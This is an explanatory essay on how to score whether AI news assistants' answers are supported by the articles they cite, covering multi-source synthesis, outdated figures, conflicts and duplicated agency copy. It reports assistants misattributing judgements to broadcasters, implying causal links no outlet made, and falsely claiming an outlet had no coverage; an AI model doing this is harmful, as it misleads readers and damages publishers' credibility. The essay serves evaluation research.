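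Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The cited Tagesschau page contained no such description. If another outlet used those words, a check against a wide reference set could pass the claim. The answer would still wrongly attribute to Tagesschau a judgement about a head of government that its page didn't make.

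### Two facts side by side, or an inference from both

Articles can jointly support a claim in two ways. In the first, each outlet supports half of a sentence. For example, a shorter answer might say "The £4 million repairs will keep the bridge closed until 14 April". Splitting that sentence into two claims removes most of the difficulty. In the second, the claim can't be split, as with the marathon claim. A doesn't mention the marathon and B doesn't mention the reopening date, so a checker needs both articles to see that 30 March falls within the closure.

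*Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, has its judge assess the cited pages together when an answer cites several. The judge splits a claim into propositions and gives 2 points if the pages support all of them and contradict none, 1 point if they support only some, and 0 if they support none. Under these rules, for the prompt's example claim "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", a page with the launch date and a page with the funding earn 2 points together, while the launch page alone earns 1. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) also assesses all the cited passages together, but its prompt allows a statement to count as fully supported when they support "most information" in it, so a wrong detail could get through.

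Scoring whole sentences against separate pages penalizes answers that combine sources. Suppose the bridge answer cites A after its first sentence, both articles after its second, B after its third and nothing after its fourth. ALCE would pass three of the four sentences. ARGUE would pass two, because neither article alone supports everything in the second sentence. Martin and colleagues object that sentence-level rules reward unnatural text made of short, single-claim sentences, so they score claims instead. But when they adapted RAGAS, they compared each claim with one document at a time because the documents were too long to combine. A claim like the one about the marathon would probably fail that version.

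Even when the sources are read jointly, anything the model added from memory should count as unsupported. If the answer had said "The bridge, which opened in 1931, closed on 3 March" and linked to A, the opening date would have no source. *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a similar sentence about network hardware, where the cited page covers hubs but not switches. It lets annotators add the code 0 for the part that comes from the model's own knowledge. It also withholds the top rating even when the link is the best one available, because the link may lead people to trust the whole sentence.

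### Links that no outlet reported

Suppose article B also mentions that the council cut its inspection budget in 2022, and the assistant writes that the cracks went unnoticed *because* the council had cut inspections. Both facts are in the articles, but neither outlet connected them, and the connection doesn't follow, since the cracks may have formed last month. Someone who accepts everything in both articles could still reject this sentence, but not the marathon claim.

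Copilot made a similar connection when the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer mentioned Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump and the argument over the salute, and implied that one had led to the other. It attributed this to ZDF, but the page it cited was a photo gallery that didn't specifically address the question. A checker that reduced the answer to "Musk resigned" and "people argued about the salute" could have passed both claims and missed the implied link. A causal link, like the order of events, therefore needs to be checked as a separate claim.

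Models also fill in missing links when they answer questions. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented news, so that no model could know the events from training. GPT-4o wrote 15 storylines of ten events each and 1,800 articles about them. Many questions needed facts from two events. For example, one article said that a blogger, Selvia Renek, had published an investigation that spread under the hashtag #SourcingScandal, and another said that Renek doubted whether a certification programme was robust enough. The question asked what the author of the #SourcingScandal investigation had questioned about the programme.

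Glockner and colleagues knew which sentences each question required, so they could remove one to ensure that the remaining articles no longer supported an answer. Models chose from seven options, one of which was "unanswerable". The best open model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, answered 79% of the two-fact questions correctly when given all the articles, but recognised only 42% of the incomplete ones as unanswerable. On a smaller sample, the corresponding figures for GPT-4 Turbo were 88% and 25%. Models did worst when the articles still contained the answer but lacked the fact linking it to the question, as when nothing identified Renek as the investigation's author. In 70% to 91% of these errors, they gave the answer that would have been correct with the missing article.

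The models may have been guessing from the wording of the questions. GPT-4 Turbo got 54% of a sample of two-fact questions right without any articles, when chance would give 25%. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better. But evaluators can easily miss this error, because the answer is right even though the articles don't establish it. Checking whether two reports are about the same person, company or incident is the step most likely to go wrong when an answer merges them.

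### Deaths in the Myanmar earthquake

The Myanmar earthquake struck on 28 March 2025, and the reported death toll rose for days afterwards. About two months later, public broadcasters asked four assistants how many people had died, and 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. The share was about the same for the question on Trump's trade war. The 47% also includes faults such as missing context, but the EBU lists the earthquake among the fast-moving stories that assistants handled badly.

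By then the toll was no longer changing much, but the early articles were still online, each with the figure for the day it was published. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often "combine information from articles published at different times", and that the result can mislead readers about how a story developed.

Suppose one article from the day after an earthquake reports 1,000 dead and 2,400 injured, and another from a week later reports 3,000 dead and 4,500 injured. An assistant writes that 3,000 people died and 2,400 were injured. Each number appears in one of the articles, so the support rate is 100% if the evaluator ignores dates. But no one reported those two figures together, and the answer gives a higher ratio of deaths to injuries than either article did.

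Adding a date to each claim fixes the check. "As of 29 March, 2,400 people were injured" passes, but the same claim without the date, in an answer written in May, should fail against the later article. An evaluator who uses all available reporting also has to decide whether an update replaces an earlier article or whether both still count. A later death toll normally replaces an earlier one, but a later article may be a background piece that repeats an old number.

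The same confusion can arise from a single page. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis and then that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the same Wikipedia page for both. An answer the BBC received about bird flu said that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", a claim taken from a 2006 BBC article.

### Disagreements that disappear

Outlets can also disagree on the same day. Whether an answer should mention this depends on why they disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses categories from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), including complementary information, where several answers are all correct, conflicting opinions or research findings, and conflict due to outdated information. An answer can combine complementary reports. It should normally use the newest figure when an old one is out of date. If two outlets give different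 repair costs and nobody knows which is right, the answer should give both.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that many methods for scoring support pass a claim if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it. In their example, each of six claims has at least one supporting document, so the six would get a perfect score under FActScore, even though four of them also have a document against them.

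ConflictScore labels every claim against every document separately and reports two numbers. One is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, which is 4/6, or 0.67, in the example. The other is the average over all claims of

$$\frac{\text{documents that contradict the claim}}{\text{documents that support or contradict it}},$$

which is 0.38. Lower is better for both. To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues used 2,293 examples from existing datasets, and Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly determined whether the documents conflicted in 93% of them.

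They then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics and asked for a three-paragraph report. About half of the claims in the reports agreed with one page but conflicted with another. Telling the models to hedge, attribute information and note conflicts hardly helped. The share of such claims fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 52.7% to 51.2% for GPT-5.4-Nano, and it rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

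These scores may understate how well the instructions worked. A model might write "One outlet puts the cost at £4 million and another at £6 million", which the splitting program could turn into "the cost is £4 million" and "the cost is £6 million". Each claim then conflicts with one of the pages, and the score falls even though the original sentence disclosed the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened when models followed the detailed instructions. A fairer check would keep "one outlet puts" in the claim.

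In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), models given conflicting evidence from ordinary text and structured databases did not reliably work out which to trust. This is another reason to prefer answers that show a disagreement to answers that resolve it without telling the reader.

### Copies counted as confirmation

News agencies sell the same report to many outlets. If five sites print an agency's figure of £4 million, they provide only one piece of evidence for it, even if the answer links to all five. An answer that says "several outlets report" the figure is literally correct but suggests that several newsrooms checked it.

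In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source a model follows when two sources disagree. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and companies, with each pair disagreeing on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how far the attribution changed the probability that a model would choose one answer over the other. The 13 open models they tested generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also found that repetition alone can change which source a model follows.

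The order reversed when the less trusted source appeared twice. Given one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media users, all the models came to prefer the social media version. The average shift was 33.9 percentage points when the two tables came from different users and 30.0 points when both came from the same user. When Schuster and colleagues put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points. So the models responded mainly to seeing the text twice and only slightly to how many users were named as its source.

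Instructing models to disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. The models had to choose between two tables and couldn't reason at length, so a current news assistant may behave differently. An assistant could still favor an early death toll that dozens of sites copied over a single later report.

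Evaluators can make the same mistake. If five copies of an agency report support a figure of £4 million and one independent article gives £6 million, ConflictScore's ratio for the £4 million claim is 1/6, which looks like mild disagreement. Counting the copies as one source raises the ratio to 1/2. Agency credits and near-identical wording reveal most copies, but two articles written separately from the same press release are harder to spot.

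### Tests with two to ten articles

In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) measured how models summarise several articles at once. They assembled DiverseSumm, a set of 245 news stories with ten articles each, mostly from March 2023. For each story they kept questions that several articles answered differently, such as what insulin prices mean for the healthcare system. People judged whether each sentence of a summary was faithful to the articles, and how many of the different answers the summary included.

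| | Faithful sentences | Differing answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (long version) | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| LongChat-7B | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.4% | 13.4% |

The two OpenAI models rarely wrote anything that the articles didn't support, but they left out almost two thirds of the points on which the articles differed. The researchers had tuned the prompts to include as many views as possible, though a short summary can't include them all. Models covered an answer more often when more articles contained it, so they were most likely to omit minority views.

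A year later, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) reported an apparently opposite result in *From Single to Multi*. They asked five models to list the points that two to ten news articles made about a given subtopic, and up to 45% of the points the models listed were "hallucinated". The articles were artificial, written from known lists of points. GPT-4o-mini counted a point as hallucinated if it matched nothing on the original list for that subtopic.

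Belem and colleagues also examined more than 700 points by hand. Only 0% to 9% of the errors were fabrications, depending on the model and the task, and another 9% to 36% misrepresented a detail. Most of the rest were off the subtopic, redundant or too general to be useful. These findings make the news results look much less alarming. Even if 45% of a model's points were errors and 9% of those were fabrications, only about 4% of all its points would be fabricated.

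When one version of the task asked for points that appeared in more than one article, the error rate rose by about ten percentage points, and 59% to 67% of the errors were points that only one article contained. Those points broke the instruction, but they weren't hallucinations, because an article supported them. Belem and colleagues also found that when their automatic check wrongly marked a point as hallucinated, it was usually because the model had merged two ideas from the list. The merged points were accurate, but the check looks for only one match at a time.

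| Test | How it judges support | What happens to a claim that needs two articles |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseSumm | People compare each sentence with the articles | It can pass |
| Belem and colleagues | A model matches each point with one known point | It may fail |
| NeoQA | The designers know which facts are necessary | The question requires it |
| ConflictScore | A model checks one document at a time and accepts partial support | It passes if one article supports part of it, even if the rest has no support |

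Automatic checking against many articles at once was unreliable in 2023. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged DiverseSumm summaries against all ten articles, its agreement with people ranged from slightly negative to weak (correlations of −0.12 to 0.16). GPT-4 reached 0.19 to 0.27 when it checked one article at a time. Because GPT-4 was also the better model, the comparison doesn't show that checking articles separately works better. But Liu and colleagues warned in 2026 that models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details when they receive all the documents together.

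### A scoring scheme for synthesis

A scheme that treats accurate synthesis fairly has to keep apart several things that a single support rate combines. The following steps would do it:

1. Save the cited pages when the answer appears, note their dates and group copies of the same report.
2. Split the answer into claims, keeping words such as "because" and "according to" as claims of their own where they matter.
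3. For each claim, record which article supports it, or which articles support it only together.
4. Record whether the answer credits the right outlet.
5. Record whether another article disagrees, and whether the answer mentions this.
6. Separately, check whether the claim is true, using evidence from outside the set if necessary.

Suppose the bridge answer attributes the £4 million figure to A and also cites article C, which gives the repair cost as £6 million. Fact-checkers later find that the diversion adds 15 minutes, so B was wrong, but they can't determine the repair cost.

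| Claim | Support | Credit | Disagreement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on 3 March | A | Right | None | True |
| Cracks in two supports | A | Right | None | True |
| 12,000 vehicles a day | A | Right | None | True |
| Closed until 14 April | A | Right | None | True |
| Repairs cost £4 million | B | Wrong, names A | C says £6 million; not mentioned | Unsettled |
| Diversion adds 25 minutes | B | Right | None | False |
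| Shut on marathon day | A and B together | Right, links to both | None | True |
| Opened in 1931 | None | None given | None | True |

The evaluator can report that the articles support seven of the eight claims, that the answer credits six of those seven correctly, that it does not disclose the one disagreement, and that six of the seven claims with a settled answer are true. Each result calls for a different fix. The developer should correct the credit for the repair cost, mention C's figure, and add a link for the opening date. The wrong diversion time comes from B, so more careful writing would not have prevented the error, but a better choice of source might have.

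Averaging these numbers into one score would allow a perfect record on support to make up for crediting an outlet with something it never published.

Here, the joint support rate is 87.5% and the rate for one article at a time is 75%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, or one claim in eight. These claims depend on the assistant's own reasoning across articles. They include sound inferences and, if the checker is too generous, false causal links, so an editor with limited time should read them first.

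ConflictScore, which compares every claim with every document, took about six hours to run on 2,293 test items with Claude Haiku 4.5. For eight claims and three articles, the scheme needs 24 comparisons, and then the two claims that no single article supports have to be checked against the articles together. An automatic checker could do most of the comparisons, but for some time a person will probably have to decide whether a disagreement is real or only reflects an old article.

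### Can almost any claim find support?

One objection to the scheme is that a wide reference set makes the test too easy. Somewhere on the web there is a page that agrees with nearly anything. Errors by the checker add to the problem. If a checker wrongly passes a false claim 1% of the time when it compares it with one irrelevant article, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* articles lets the claim through is

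$$1-0.99^k.$$

If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 10% for ten articles, 17% for the 19 pages that Perplexity listed for NRK, and 63% for a hundred. The true figures would probably be lower, because a checker that misjudges a claim once may misjudge it again, but they would still rise with the number of articles.

The objection applies strongly to measuring support against all available reporting, but much less to measuring it against the pages an answer cites. Vykopal and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity six. GPT-5's passages, particularly uncited ones, therefore had over three times as many pages that could support them, yet Perplexity's support rate was slightly higher. Extra pages don't seem to have raised scores much at this scale, although the two products also wrote different answers.

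Adding sources to the set can lower a score if contradictions count. The claim that repairs cost £4 million would get a full score from *Dr.Credit*'s judge against B alone, but not against B and C together. The test becomes too easy mainly when evaluators look only for support.

Poor sources are a more serious problem. Across all the assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sites in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable pages, but in answers that cited at least one, such pages supported about 60% of the claims. The scheme can easily include the study's credibility ratings as a note beside each supporting article, though small local papers often have no rating.

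The cited pages are the best default for measuring support, with copies grouped and weak sources marked. Wider reporting is more useful for finding disagreements that the answer left out and for checking whether a claim is true. An evaluator who uses wider reporting to measure support should report that score next to the narrower ones, as with the bridge example's scores of 50%, 75% and 87.5%.

### What one publisher can fairly ask for

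The outlet that published article A may care more about what the answer attributes to it than about how much of the answer the articles jointly support (87.5%). The 50% figure from comparing the whole answer with A is a poor measure of this because it counts facts from B as distortions of A. The outlet has no grounds to object when the answer also includes those facts, such as the length of the diversion.

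A better measure is the share of the claims credited to A alone that A supports. The last version of the bridge answer credits five claims to A alone: the four that A reported and the repair cost. A supports four of the five, so the score is 80%. If the answer had credited the repair cost to B, this score would have been 100%, while the score for the whole answer against A would have stayed at 50%.

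Support rates don't capture some kinds of harm to publishers. ChatGPT said it had no information from the broadcaster ZDF about the World Cup, and Perplexity said the same about Vladimir Putin. Both statements were false, and ZDF considered them damaging to its reputation. NRK worried that invented links to its site could make readers think it had deleted articles on divisive subjects. Evaluators need to treat statements about an outlet's coverage as claims and check them against its archive.

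Publishers may also want to know how much of their reporting reaches the reader. The original DiverseSumm questions are too few to show this, since 78% of the stories have three or fewer. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) added ten questions for every article, or 100 per story, which is enough to measure how much of each article a summary covers. Huang and colleagues had found that the more faithful models drew mostly on the articles at the beginning and end of their input and neglected those in the middle. An outlet's reporting could therefore get less coverage because of where its article appears in the input.

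An answer that covers little of one article isn't necessarily unfair to it, because the other articles may report the same facts. A publisher has a stronger complaint when only its article reported something important, such as C's higher estimate for the bridge, and the answer cites the article but leaves that fact out.
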